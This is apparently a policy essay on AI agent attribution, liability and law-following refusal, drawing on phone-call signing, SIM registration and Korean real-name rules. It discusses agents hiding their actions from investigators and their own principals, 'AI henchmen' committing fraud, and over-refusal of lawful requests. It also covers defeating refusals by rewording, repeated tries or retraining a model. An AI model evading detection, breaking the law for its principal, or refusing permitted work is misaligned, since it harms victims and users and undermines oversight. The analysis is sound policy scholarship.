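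In the three refund stories, the A-corp would not protect Ms Rao from liability if she ordered the fraud. If the agent chose the fraud, the A-corp would have to repay the shop, and she would risk only what she had put into the A-corp unless she had been careless. The A-corp would also have to pay if an outsider hijacked an agent that held a valid permission. That is hard on an innocent owner, but it gives the shop a clear defendant and the managing agent a strong reason to limit permissions.

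One objection to A-corps is that they would shield their owners from liability. An owner could put £1,000 into one, let it run risks worth £50,000 and lose only the £1,000. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people might evade liability by shifting it onto an agent, and note that limited companies already raise this worry. They also doubt that AI needs legal personhood, since existing rules on injury, property and companies may be enough.

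Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that owners would still lose their stake, and that courts can already reach an owner's personal assets when a company has too little money for its activities or serves as a cover for fraud. They want courts to use this power readily against A-corps. They argue that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented would deter nothing. They add that limited liability would encourage people to register their agents, and that lawmakers could remove it later if it worked badly.

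The deterrence argument is weaker than it looks. Even if an owner could not have stopped a particular fraud, full liability would encourage owners to buy insurance or not run the agent at all. It would also leave fewer victims unpaid. The point about registration is stronger, because unlimited claims would keep owners out of the registry, much as heavy penalties would put people off signing. But a fraudster could register a straw owner, and the authors accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. They want the law to eventually require A-corps for agents that act in public and to make businesses check their credentials.

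Lawmakers have begun to consider companies of this kind. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software. When Hadfield and colleagues wrote on 27 August 2026, the Argentine Congress was considering a bill from President Javier Milei to give AI agents legal personhood in a form like the A-corp. Delaware lawmakers had introduced a similar proposal in July for a new type of company called an "Artificial Intelligence Company".

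## What earlier identification schemes achieved

Agent identifiers are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on crime, but governments have required similar identification for phone calls, website comments, SIM cards and drones. The US scheme for phone calls has the best data and most resembles signed agent requests.

### How American carriers sign phone calls

A caller can make almost any number appear on the recipient's screen, just as a bot can put any name in its User-Agent header. Fraudsters use this to pose as banks and government offices. Since 2021 the United States has required phone companies, or carriers, to counter it with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the US telecoms regulator, describes how it works:

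1. A carrier obtains a token from a central administrator, which shows that it may take part. One of 11 approved authorities then issues a certificate for its signing key.
2. When a customer makes a call, the carrier writes a short record containing the calling number, the carrier's name and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. It signs the record and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
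3. Other carriers pass the record along with the call.
4. The recipient's carrier checks the signature and can use the result when it decides whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

The signature identifies the carrier but not the caller, so investigators still have to ask the carrier for the customer's name. The grade, called an attestation, has three levels. The figures below come from *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) by TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software and counts the calls its customers receive from other carriers.

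| Level | What the carrier vouches for | Share of calls received | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified their link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | Neither, for example because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

Robocalls are automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice. Many are lawful, such as appointment reminders. A call graded C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as a call graded A, so the grades help distinguish robocalls from other calls. But carriers give so many As that about 39% of the robocalls in these three groups were graded A.

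### How calls lose their signatures

The three shares in the table add up to 47.5%, but TransNexus reports that 54.8% of all calls arrived with a signature in August and doesn't explain the difference. By either figure, about half of all calls arrived unsigned.

One cause is old equipment. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet protocols, so a call that crosses an older stretch of network loses its signed record, even if every carrier is honest. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade associations for smaller carriers, told the FCC that the system won't work properly without rules for connecting networks by internet protocol.

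Dishonest carriers may also exploit the gap. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025) reported that only 38.8% of calls arrived signed. The company suspected, but offered no proof, that some carriers were deliberately routing calls over old networks to hide that they had signed them. The FCC now proposes to bar carriers from accepting unsigned calls over internet-protocol networks.

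The signed share has risen quickly since then, reaching 48.8% in June 2026 (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026*, 2026) and 54.3% in July. Part of the rise since 2025 may come from a change in the sample. TransNexus described its sources as "well over a hundred" carriers in October 2025 and as "hundreds" in 2026, and the added carriers may receive a higher share of signed calls than the others.

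Signing rates also differed widely between large and small companies. TNS (2026), which sells robocall protection, found that carriers signed 85% of the traffic between the seven largest companies in 2025, but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones. By October 2026, 4,853 of the 11,467 phone companies registered with the FCC had fully installed the technology, according to a consumer group's analysis in ConsumerAffairs' *Robocall scams are costing consumers more in 2026, report finds* (2026).

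### Carriers that vouched for fraudsters

An A grade means little if a carrier gives it to any paying customer. According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026), the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls in their traffic gave an A to 98.6% of their calls that month. The figure fell to 71% in August, but one company can change it substantially because the group has only ten carriers.

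The FCC cites an estimate from Numeracle, a company that sells caller-identity services, that 48% of illegal calls carry an A-level attestation. Banking groups analysed 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that carried an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

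The system's designers expected some carriers to sign calls incorrectly, so they planned for its governing body, STI-GA (2026), to be able to revoke a carrier's token. A carrier without a token can't renew its certificates and soon can't sign calls. STI-GA oversees more than 1,900 participating carriers, but it told FCC staff that on its own initiative it had permanently revoked tokens only over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It had also revoked some after FCC enforcement actions, and it had reinstated carriers that corrected their grading. As far as the FCC knows, it has never suspended a certificate issuer.

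The FCC thinks the governing body relies on an overly formal complaints process and may be too lenient. The body's income from fees that carriers pay for tokens may also be a factor. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that the governing body vet applicants properly, collect evidence from companies that analyse calls, and permanently remove offenders.

### Fewer complaints, but not clearly fewer robocalls

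Complaints about unwanted calls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fell sharply after carriers began signing. The FTC's *DNC Data Book 2025* gives these totals for fiscal years, which end in September:

| Fiscal year | All complaints | Robocall complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01 million | 3.43 million |
| 2022 | 3.05 million | 1.84 million |
| 2023 | 2.12 million | 1.16 million |
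| 2024 | 2.09 million | 1.10 million |
| 2025 | 2.62 million | 1.60 million |

The number of robocalls barely moved. The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received between 50 and 55 billion a year over the five years to 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. YouMail's total includes lawful calls, so it could hide a fall in illegal ones. People may also complain less because their phones now label or block suspicious calls. Robocalls may have fallen more recently, since YouMail's count of scam and unwanted calls dropped from nearly 2.5 billion a month in 2025 to about 2.1 billion in 2026. But over the same period, the average reported loss to a phone scam rose by almost 8%, to $3,973.

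The FCC's complaint figures allow a sharper test, because signing is aimed at false numbers in particular. In the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), complaints about false caller ID fell by 49% between 2021 and 2024, from 57,075 to 29,180. Complaints in the category that covers automated and prerecorded calls fell by 28%, and those about sales calls to people on the Do Not Call list by 25%. This is only weak evidence that signing made false numbers harder to use, because one complaint can count in several categories, many people can't tell whether a number was false, and the large carriers came under the rule at about the same time, which leaves no group for comparison.

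Enforcement is the main rival explanation for the fall in robocalls. YouMail's chief executive, Alex Quilici, says in The Western Journal's *Why The Robocall Plague Seems to Only Be Getting Worse* (2026) that falls in recent years track enforcement actions directly. *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026) gives the clearest example. In 2021 one campaign selling car warranties made more than 5 billion calls in three months, and the calls fell by 80% within a day of the FCC ordering carriers to act against them. Rupy, a telecoms lawyer who helped to set up the industry's call-tracing effort, also cites a 50% drop in timeshare calls in 2017 and a 60% drop in health insurance calls in 2019. Both drops came before carriers had to sign calls, so enforcement can work without signatures. Robocall complaints also peaked before then, in fiscal 2017, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress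 on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026).

The FCC's first official review of the caller ID authentication system, in 2022, does not settle whether the system reduced illegal calls. According to INCOMPAS and CCA, the FCC chose to judge the system by how well it authenticated caller ID instead.

### Tracing improved more than punishment

The phone industry's official tracing body traces a suspicious call by asking the last carrier who handed it the call, then repeating the question with each earlier carrier back to the start. Industry Traceback Group (2025) reports 3,606 traces of suspected robocalls in 2024, averaging 4.9 steps, down from 5.9 the year before. The group identified the carrier that had signed the call in 70% of traces, and in 55% the signer was also the carrier where the call began. In those cases, a signature could in principle let an investigator skip the carriers in between.

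Offenders have adapted. The group found impostor companies that copied the names and web domains of real carriers, and more carriers claiming they couldn't find the call in their records. In about 7% of completed traces, a carrier reported that somebody had hacked its customer's account, much as an AI agent's principal might blame a stolen key. Some of those reports are presumably true. The share of completed traces that ended with the caller warned or cut off fell from 84% in 2023 to 69% in 2024.

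Collecting penalties proved even harder. In 2024 the FCC issued one fine under the main robocall laws, $6 million against Steve Kramer, the man behind the fake Biden calls. Investigators had traced the calls and named him, but he had not paid by the end of the year. Neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any robocall fines in 2024, and the FCC has referred unpaid fines in ten cases to the department, the earliest in 2018.

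Cutting off carriers is quicker. On 13 November 2026 the FCC removed from its database eight companies that had ignored tracing requests, and other carriers had two days to block all their traffic (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). The FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025. But a new internet phone company is cheap to start, and in 2024 the tracing group found 275 carriers it had never seen before.

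Pressure on carriers also seems to push fraudsters toward more expensive methods. Rupy describes hacked office phone systems and SIM boxes, devices that send calls through large numbers of mobile phone cards. SIM boxes bypass the signature checks, but somebody usually has to keep them inside the United States, where police can seize them and make arrests. An identification scheme that only partly works may therefore help by driving some offenders out of countries that the courts can't reach.

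### South Korea's real-name rule

From 2007 to 2012, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them comment. Supporters of the law wanted to curb abuse and false rumours after a series of celebrity suicides that people linked to malicious comments. The law first covered sites with more than 300,000 visitors, and later those with more than 100,000, according to Poynter (2012).

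Studies disagree about how much the law achieved. Poynter reports that the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, used the start of the law in July 2007 as a natural experiment and found a significant overall drop in abusive language. Neither result cleanly isolates the law's effect, because sites may have become stricter about deleting abuse in the same months, and the news that people were arguing about also changed.

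Some abuse probably moved instead of stopping. Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* says that abusive commenters posted on foreign sites, which the law did not cover. Korean sites could link a comment to a person because they had checked the commenter's resident registration number. That link could deter someone only if a victim or prosecutor was likely to use it.

The checks also left websites holding personal data that hackers could steal. In July 2011, hackers allegedly took the personal details of a reported 35 million people from SK Communications, which ran the popular sites Nate and Cyworld. The real-name rule made the breach worse, according to Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users to use their real names*.

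On 23 August 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the law requiring real names online. All eight judges agreed that it discouraged dissent because people feared punishment (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). A separate real-name rule for election periods lasted until January 2021, when the court found that it also violated the rights to anonymous speech and to control over one's own information (Constitutional Court of Korea, 2021, *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*).

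### Registration of mobile phone cards

Many countries require anyone who buys a prepaid SIM card to prove their identity. Police can then look up the buyer's name from a phone number. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* reports that more governments try this every year, despite growing evidence that it doesn't solve the problems it's meant to solve.

GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, reported in *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Users* (2013) and again in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) that it had found no evidence that registration reduces crime. GSMA has a reason to be sceptical, since operators have to carry out the checks, but ENACT (2020), a project on organised crime in Africa, also found no evidence that registration reduces crime or improves law enforcement. The evidence is missing mostly because there are few good studies.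 A country usually registers everyone's cards under one national law, so researchers have no unregistered region to compare, and crime rises and falls for many other reasons.

Mexico introduced SIM registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. A policy assessment had found that it did not help to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted, according to a GSMA passage in Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*. Extortion rose by 40% while registration was in force, according to *From anonymity to accountability*, a blog post by Cerillion, which sells software to telecoms operators. The rise doesn't show that registration increased extortion, which might have risen even faster without it. Cerillion also reports that criminals used up to 18 SIM cards in a single extortion scheme.

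The weak point of SIM registration is the link between the registered name and the person using the phone. Statewatch notes that a criminal can get somebody else to buy the card, which is another form of the straw principal problem. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* warns that the rules can create an underground market in stolen and fraudulently registered cards. ENACT points out that Tanzania's law had no provision for cancelling a registration as soon as the state issued a death certificate, so criminals could keep using a dead person's details.

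### Drones that broadcast an identity

Since March 2024, the United States has enforced Remote ID, a rule requiring most drones that need registration to broadcast an identifier by radio, along with their position and, for newer models, the position of the person flying them. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can match the identifier to an owner and pass the name to police. The pilot's position may be more useful than the name, because police can use it to find the pilot directly.

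The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in June 2024 that state, local and tribal police had limited knowledge of the drone identification signal and how to use it in investigations. The FAA was working on a way to give police the information directly but had no plan or timetable for releasing it. Even if every pilot had complied, an officer in a park would have been unable to trace a drone to its owner.

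The audit does not show what share of pilots comply, and neither does the number of registered drones, since a registered drone may not be broadcasting. Measuring compliance would take equipment, such as radar, that also detects drones that broadcast nothing. An identification scheme for agents would likewise fail to detect agents that pass as people.

### Which lessons carry over to agents

A shop can automatically check an agent's registration at every request and shut out a cancelled agent at once, whereas a SIM register is mostly useful after a crime. American phone calls already allow a similar automatic check, but it did little about carriers that graded calls dishonestly, because the governing body hardly ever revoked a carrier's token. Fast checking is useful only if somebody has the duty and the incentive to cancel registrations. TransNexus encourages carriers to keep their own records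 of which signers send robocalls. Shops could keep similar records on registries and refuse those that vouch for too many fraudsters.

Re-entry is a much worse problem with agents because they are so easy to create. The American authorities struggled with a few hundred new phone companies a year, each of which had to file at least some paperwork. A fraudster could create thousands of agents in a minute, so bans would have to apply to the principal or to the company that issued the credentials. The Mexican case suggests that even these bans would fail if names were easy to borrow.

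American phone carriers had a legal duty to sign calls, a single national regulator and one agreed standard, but after five years only about half of calls arrived signed. Agents' requests pass through proxies and delegation chains in many countries, under several competing standards, so many will probably arrive unsigned for years.

South Korea's experience favours designs like China's national system, in which websites never hold the names. But moving the names to a registry makes the registry a more attractive target, and it doesn't address the court's objection that people may keep quiet if they know the state can identify them.

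None of these schemes was set up so that anyone could measure its effect properly. To test whether agent registration works, a government could record fraud across several sectors or regions for a year, require registration in only one of them at first, and compare how fraud changes there and in the others. It would also need to count frauds by unsigned agents.

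## Whether enforcement after the fact can replace refusal

One view is that enforcement after the fact lacks only a reliable way to trace every agent to its principal. With that in place, the law might be able to treat agents like other tools and punish their principals afterwards, and agents would not need to refuse illegal commands. On this view, courts judge legality better than a program that has to decide in seconds, because they have evidence and time. The threat of a penalty would also influence loyal agents, since an agent that serves its principal will avoid actions that could get the principal fined. Police will have agents of their own, so investigations can speed up along with crime.

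No legal scholar seems to fully defend the claim that enforcement after the fact can replace refusal, but some hold parts of it. Some participants at the Cambridge workshop trusted liability to restrain private companies. The proceedings, published by Lawfare, cite Anat Lior for a version of this view based on employers' liability and Mihailis Diamantis for one based on corporate liability. Neither version requires agents to carry out illegal orders.

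Some people who want better identification also want agents to refuse certain actions. Hadfield and colleagues, who proposed the licence plate for agents, suggest that developers could train agents to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a human explicitly asks for them. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, proposes registering agents because the law cannot work without ways to identify responsible actors, trace causes and make sure money is available to settle disputes. His argument makes attribution necessary for enforcement, which is a weaker claim than that enforcement makes refusal unnecessary.

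### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968. In the simplest form of that account, a penalty deters a crime when the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. For a crime committed through an agent, the chance of punishment is the product of the chances that each of the five links between harm and penalty holds.

Suppose the refund fraudster takes the scheme to hundreds of shops and could clear $80,000, with a penalty of $500,000 if convicted. The figures below are invented:

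| Link | Weak attribution | Perfect attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the fraud | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Investigators tie it to the agent | 0.3 | 1 |
| Investigators tie the agent to its principal | 0.3 | 1 |
| The principal is within reach of the law | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A court imposes the penalty | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Chance of punishment** | **0.016** | **0.18** |
| **Expected penalty** | **$8,100** | **$90,000** |

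With weak attribution, the fraudster goes ahead because $80,000 is far more than $8,100. Perfect attribution alone deters the fraud by making it unprofitable.

The margin is thin, however. If investigators succeeded 90% of the time at each of the two tracing links, the expected penalty would be $72,900 and the fraud would be profitable again. To deter it, they would need to succeed about 94% of the time at each link.

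Lawmakers could raise the penalty instead. With perfect attribution, a penalty above about $444,000 would deter this fraud, but with weak attribution it would have to exceed $4.9 million. If the fraudster owns only $200,000, though, the expected penalty is at most $36,000 even with perfect attribution, so the fraud is still profitable.

Prison can make up some of the difference, since it doesn't depend on the offender's wealth. In this example, the prospect of prison would have to deter the fraudster as much as losing another $244,000 would. But the police would need the fraudster in custody, and a company can't go to prison.

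### Where liability is enough

In a 1984 article, the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety rules set in advance. Liability has the advantages that the people running an activity often know its risks better than a regulator does, and that the legal system spends money only on cases where something goes wrong. Liability works badly when the person responsible couldn't pay for all the harm or would probably never face a lawsuit.

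By these tests, liability suits much of what agents do. Errand, the company behind Ms Rao's assistant, knows its own product, has assets and can't easily disappear. If the assistant orders twenty sheets instead of two, the loss is small and a refund puts it right. A rule that made the assistant check the law before every order would cost more than it saved. The refund fraudster is hard to sue and unable to pay, and so fails the two most important tests.

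Inability to pay also affects people who mean no harm. Shavell showed in 1986 that someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to be careful. Suppose a small firm with $200,000 runs an agent that has a 1% chance of causing a $2 million accident. A $5,000 safeguard would halve that chance, preventing $10,000 of harm on average. But the firm can't lose more than $200,000, so the safeguard saves it only $1,000 on average, and it has no financial reason to buy it. Compulsory insurance could correct this, but only if insurers checked for the safeguard.

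The problem is worst when the harm is large and irreversible. If an agent helped someone cause a disaster that cost $10 billion, then even with the 18% chance of punishment from the example, the penalty would have to be about $56 billion for the principal to bear the full expected cost. Hardly anyone could pay that, and the money would not bring back anyone who died. Someone who wanted to kill people might not care about the penalty. Refusal is most valuable in these cases because it comes before the harm.

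In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment deters a risk-neutral person as much as doubling the penalty. Real offenders seem to respond differently. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites the criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 work for the finding that the certainty of getting caught matters more than the severity of the sanction. This favours attribution, which makes punishment more certain, over huge fines that make up for poor tracing. However, the finding concerns human offenders, and an agent that calculates expected costs might weigh certainty and severity equally if its principal leaves the decision to it.

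Even perfect attribution does little to deter offenders abroad. If the chance that the principal is within reach of the law falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the chance of punishment is 1.8% and the expected penalty is $9,000, barely more than with weak attribution at home. An agent that refuses illegal commands does so wherever its principal lives. Attribution also does little to deter officials with legal immunity, because no court will impose the penalty, however complete the record is.

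### Why a loyal agent might hide

Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of *Law-Following AI*, had already argued in *Law-Following AI 4* (2022) against relying on principals' liability to keep AI agents within the law. He considers an agent that harms someone while trying to benefit its principal. If the law makes the principal pay, the agent has a reason to avoid the harm. But the agent can protect its principal either by obeying the law or by not getting caught. Where obeying would interfere with the principal's goals, O'Keefe expects that a sufficiently intelligent agent would often prefer to avoid detection.

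The refund scheme shows when that would happen. Suppose attribution is perfect for anyone who doesn't try to avoid it. An agent that commits the fraud openly would gain its principal $80,000 but cost $90,000 in expected penalties, so the fraud would not pay. But suppose the agent could use a stolen key or a straw principal to lower the odds of being traced to those in the table's first column. The expected penalty would be $8,100 again, and the fraud would pay unless hiding cost more than about $71,900. A stolen key or a straw principal would surely cost far less than that.

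O'Keefe's argument is therefore sound if hiding is easy. It would fail if attribution worked even against agents that were trying to defeat it. Some evidence is outside an agent's control, such as the logs its model provider keeps. Skilled agents also make mistakes, and the ones that broke into Hugging Face left behind the name of an OpenAI server. Lawmakers could also add a penalty for hiding, but an agent that expected to escape the penalty for its original offense would expect to escape this one too.

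Agents may also deprive police of evidence they usually rely on. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a human accomplice may testify against the boss in return for a lighter sentence, while an AI agent has no sentence to reduce. Many human criminals are impulsive and make mistakes that an agent might avoid. An agent might also conceal its crimes from its own principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. Kolt (2025) adds in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents whose decisions people can't interpret and that act at great speed and scale. AI agents working for the police could offset some of these losses, but whether police or criminals would gain more from agents is an open question.

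### Whether an agent could simply follow the law

O'Keefe considered a different argument decisive. To work out its principal's expected liability, an agent has to estimate whether an act is illegal, how likely punishment is and how large the penalty would be. An agent that obeys the law needs only the first estimate. So any agent that can weigh its principal's liability could follow the law directly, and O'Keefe thinks it would be better to require that. Hiding would then be pointless, because it lowers the chance of a penalty but doesn't make an illegal act legal.

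An agent might learn from past fines and settlements which acts cost money without understanding the law behind them. That would work for common offences, but a new kind of act has no record of fines to learn from, so the agent would have to understand the law to judge its principal's liability.

An agent that can tell what is legal may still not obey, though. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that developers can't yet guarantee that an agent will do even what its principal intends. Enforcement after the fact has the same problem, because a fine on Ms Rao influences her agent's choices only if the agent reliably looks after her interests. If it doesn't, neither method controls the agent, although the fine still gives Ms Rao a reason to stop using it.

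Principals may also not want agents that refuse to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a healthy demand for "AI henchmen", agents that break the law when it benefits their principals, because every legal constraint on an agent makes the principal's goals harder to reach. Such an agent would still obey many laws, just as a smuggler carrying drugs keeps to the speed limit. This limited obedience could be enough for a principal who mainly wants to avoid trouble. O'Keefe's argument shows that refusal is feasible, but without a legal requirement, many people would probably choose an agent that doesn't refuse.

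There is also no law yet for an agent to follow, because the law imposes duties on persons and agents aren't persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, concedes that telling an AI to obey the law is at present a bit like telling a cow to obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose to solve this by making agents "legal actors", with legal duties but no rights. A simpler test, which they use in their own examples, is whether a human who did the same thing would probably be breaking the law.

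Another way to influence agents without relying on their loyalty is to punish the agents themselves. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives three reasons this may not work. Companies may be reluctant to build agents that can be punished by losing economic opportunities. It may be impossible in practice to disable agents that are more capable than people. And agents' motives may differ so much from those of people and companies that the threat of punishment has no effect. The paper describes agents that treat the law as binding as more promising, since they would comply even when nobody could punish them.

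### Refusal as a complement to liability

O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) present refusal as a complement to liability that matters most where liability is weak. They don't object to holding principals liable for what their agents do. Driving already combines both approaches, since drivers need a licence before they drive and can be sued if they hurt someone.

They also draw on how the law treats companies. Companies pay fines and damages, but states also grant charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law. A director who deliberately makes a company act illegally breaches a duty to the company itself. The authors argue that these rules exist because it is hard to monitor everything a company does, and that the same will be true of agents.

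Liability could push people towards agents that refuse illegal orders. Under one proposal, a court would treat developing or using an "AI henchman", an agent that obeys such orders, as carelessness in itself, so a victim would not have to prove any other fault. Courts could add punitive damages where a developer had recklessly failed to make its agent follow the law, and regulators could impose fines even where the agent's illegal act did no harm. These rules would need good attribution, because a victim would have to show which agent acted before showing that it was a henchman.

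O'Keefe and colleagues don't think such penalties would be enough in the most dangerous settings. Illegal acts by agents may be hard to detect, causation may be hard to prove, and companies may arrange their finances so that they can't pay. In those settings, they want agents tested for whether they follow the law before anyone may deploy them. They are most confident about this for government, but undecided about private companies, because a badly designed approval system could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom.

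One of the paper's examples shows why perfect attribution may not help. A prison warden wants to punish a prisoner for being rude, and forges a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's daily medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under American civil rights law, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably cover the damages. Suppose instead that an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing. The statute allows suits only against a "person", the state itself is immune, and the agent deceived the medical staff. Everyone knows which agent did it and whom it worked for, but the prisoner has nobody to sue. Lawmakers could close this gap by allowing suits against the government, as the paper also suggests, but a payment would not restore the prisoner's sight.

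Victims would still need attribution when refusal failed, because safeguards built into an AI system provide no remedy once harm occurs, as Chan and colleagues point out. But refusal could reduce how much tracing a society needs. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a government confident that agents obey the law to have less reason to investigate the people using them. Less tracing would benefit honest people, because registries and searches of providers' logs expose them too. This benefit would depend on the government giving up powers it no longer needed.

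### How refusal goes wrong

An agent can refuse illegal commands reliably only if it judges the law correctly. Language models have become much better at legal work. According to Lawfare's proceedings, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025, and stronger models have followed. But exam grades are limited evidence of how well an agent will judge the law at work. Law differs from place to place, good and bad legal arguments are hard to score objectively, and even briefs from the largest law firms often contain errors. The agent may also lack the facts, for example when somebody requests a picture of a torn sheet without saying what it is for.

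The agent also needs a rule for unclear cases. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it could reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict what a court would decide, which ties its judgment to a human authority. The agent would have to exclude improper influences from its prediction, because otherwise an agent that expected to hide evidence or bribe a judge would conclude that almost anything was legal. Courts also rarely rule on some laws that bind governments, so the agent would have little basis for a prediction in those cases.

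Agents that refuse too much are also a problem. Suppose one request in 10,000 is illegal, and an agent refuses 95% of illegal requests and wrongly refuses 1% of lawful ones. It would refuse about 100 lawful requests for every illegal one it stopped. These figures are invented, and a real agent might do much better or worse. But illegal requests are probably rare, so most of the people affected could be innocent, as with searches of providers' logs.

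After complaints in 2024 about Gemini's pictures, Google said the model had become more cautious than intended and had refused harmless requests. Gemini had also declined to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. The Lawfare proceedings raise a similar worry about law-following agents. If an agent learned that men commit more violent crime than women, it might refuse a man a request that it would grant a woman, which could break discrimination law.

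Even correct refusals could be oppressive. People often resent perfect enforcement of laws they support, and the proceedings cite a speed camera in Zurich that the city scrapped after it had issued millions in fines. Legislators write some rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively. If every agent strictly obeyed every rule, rules that are rarely enforced would start to restrict daily life. O'Keefe and colleagues share this concern. They want agents to follow the most important laws, such as the core of criminal law, but think agents should sometimes be able to take an action that may be illegal. They add that legal systems probably need some disobedience to change.

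Refusal would also concentrate power in whoever interprets the law. One judge's ruling could immediately change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first.

Enforcement after the fact has the advantage that a prosecutor can drop a case and a jury can acquit, whereas when an agent refuses, the act never happens and nobody reviews the decision. This advantage would shrink if attribution became nearly perfect and penalties became automatic, as they are with speed cameras. Refusal is milder than perfect enforcement as long as people can still do the task themselves, but that freedom will help them less as more work becomes practical only with an agent.

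### Repeated attempts

Refusal is also weak against people who keep trying. If an agent refuses an illegal request 95% of the time, and each try is independent, an offender who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). To reduce that chance to 5%, the agent would have to refuse about 99.7% of the time.

Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that refuses a request for a consistent reason will probably refuse the same wording again, so repeating it would help the offender less than calculated here. But the offender can learn from each refusal and reword the request, which could make later attempts more likely to succeed.

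Identifiers could limit the number of tries. If every provider cut off a principal after three refusals for serious crimes, the chance of getting through would fall from 64% to 14%. The limit would have to apply to the principal because a punished agent ID is easy to replace, as Krook notes. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes records that would permanently link each agent to its creator, and asks whether people under sanction should be able to create new agents at all. A fraudster could still get around the limit with straw principals. Seven of them would allow 21 tries and might cost little compared with $80,000.

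Banning people after a set number of refusals would also affect honest people. If providers wrongly refused 1% of lawful requests, someone who made 1,000 a year would be refused about ten times. If three refusals led to a ban across all providers, that person could lose access within months. The limit would have to count only clear attempts at serious crimes, and people would need a way to appeal. Providers would also have to share information about who asked for what, which would create another record of people's private business.

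Punishment reduces crime by making it less worth attempting, while refusal reduces it by making attempts fail. A fraudster usually loses nothing when an agent refuses, so it still makes sense to try again. Reporting serious attempts to the police would make each one risky, but an agent that refused innocent people by mistake would then also report them.

Attribution and refusal could therefore work well together. Suppose 100 people would like to commit the refund fraud. If better attribution deters half of them, and the other half get three tries each at an agent that refuses 95% of the time, about seven would succeed. Without either measure, all 100 would. This estimate optimistically assumes that the people who aren't deterred are no better than others at getting past refusals. Someone careful enough to buy a stolen key may also run a downloaded model at home, where they can try as often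 as they like and retrain the model not to refuse.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using identifiers to close some of this gap. An agent ID could certify that the agent had reached a minimum score on tests of whether it follows the law, and government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked one. The certificate would mean little if the principal could swap in another model afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the possibility of AI chips that would not run agents without such a certificate. This could cover people who run their own models, but it would give whoever issues the certificates a say over which agents everyone else may run.
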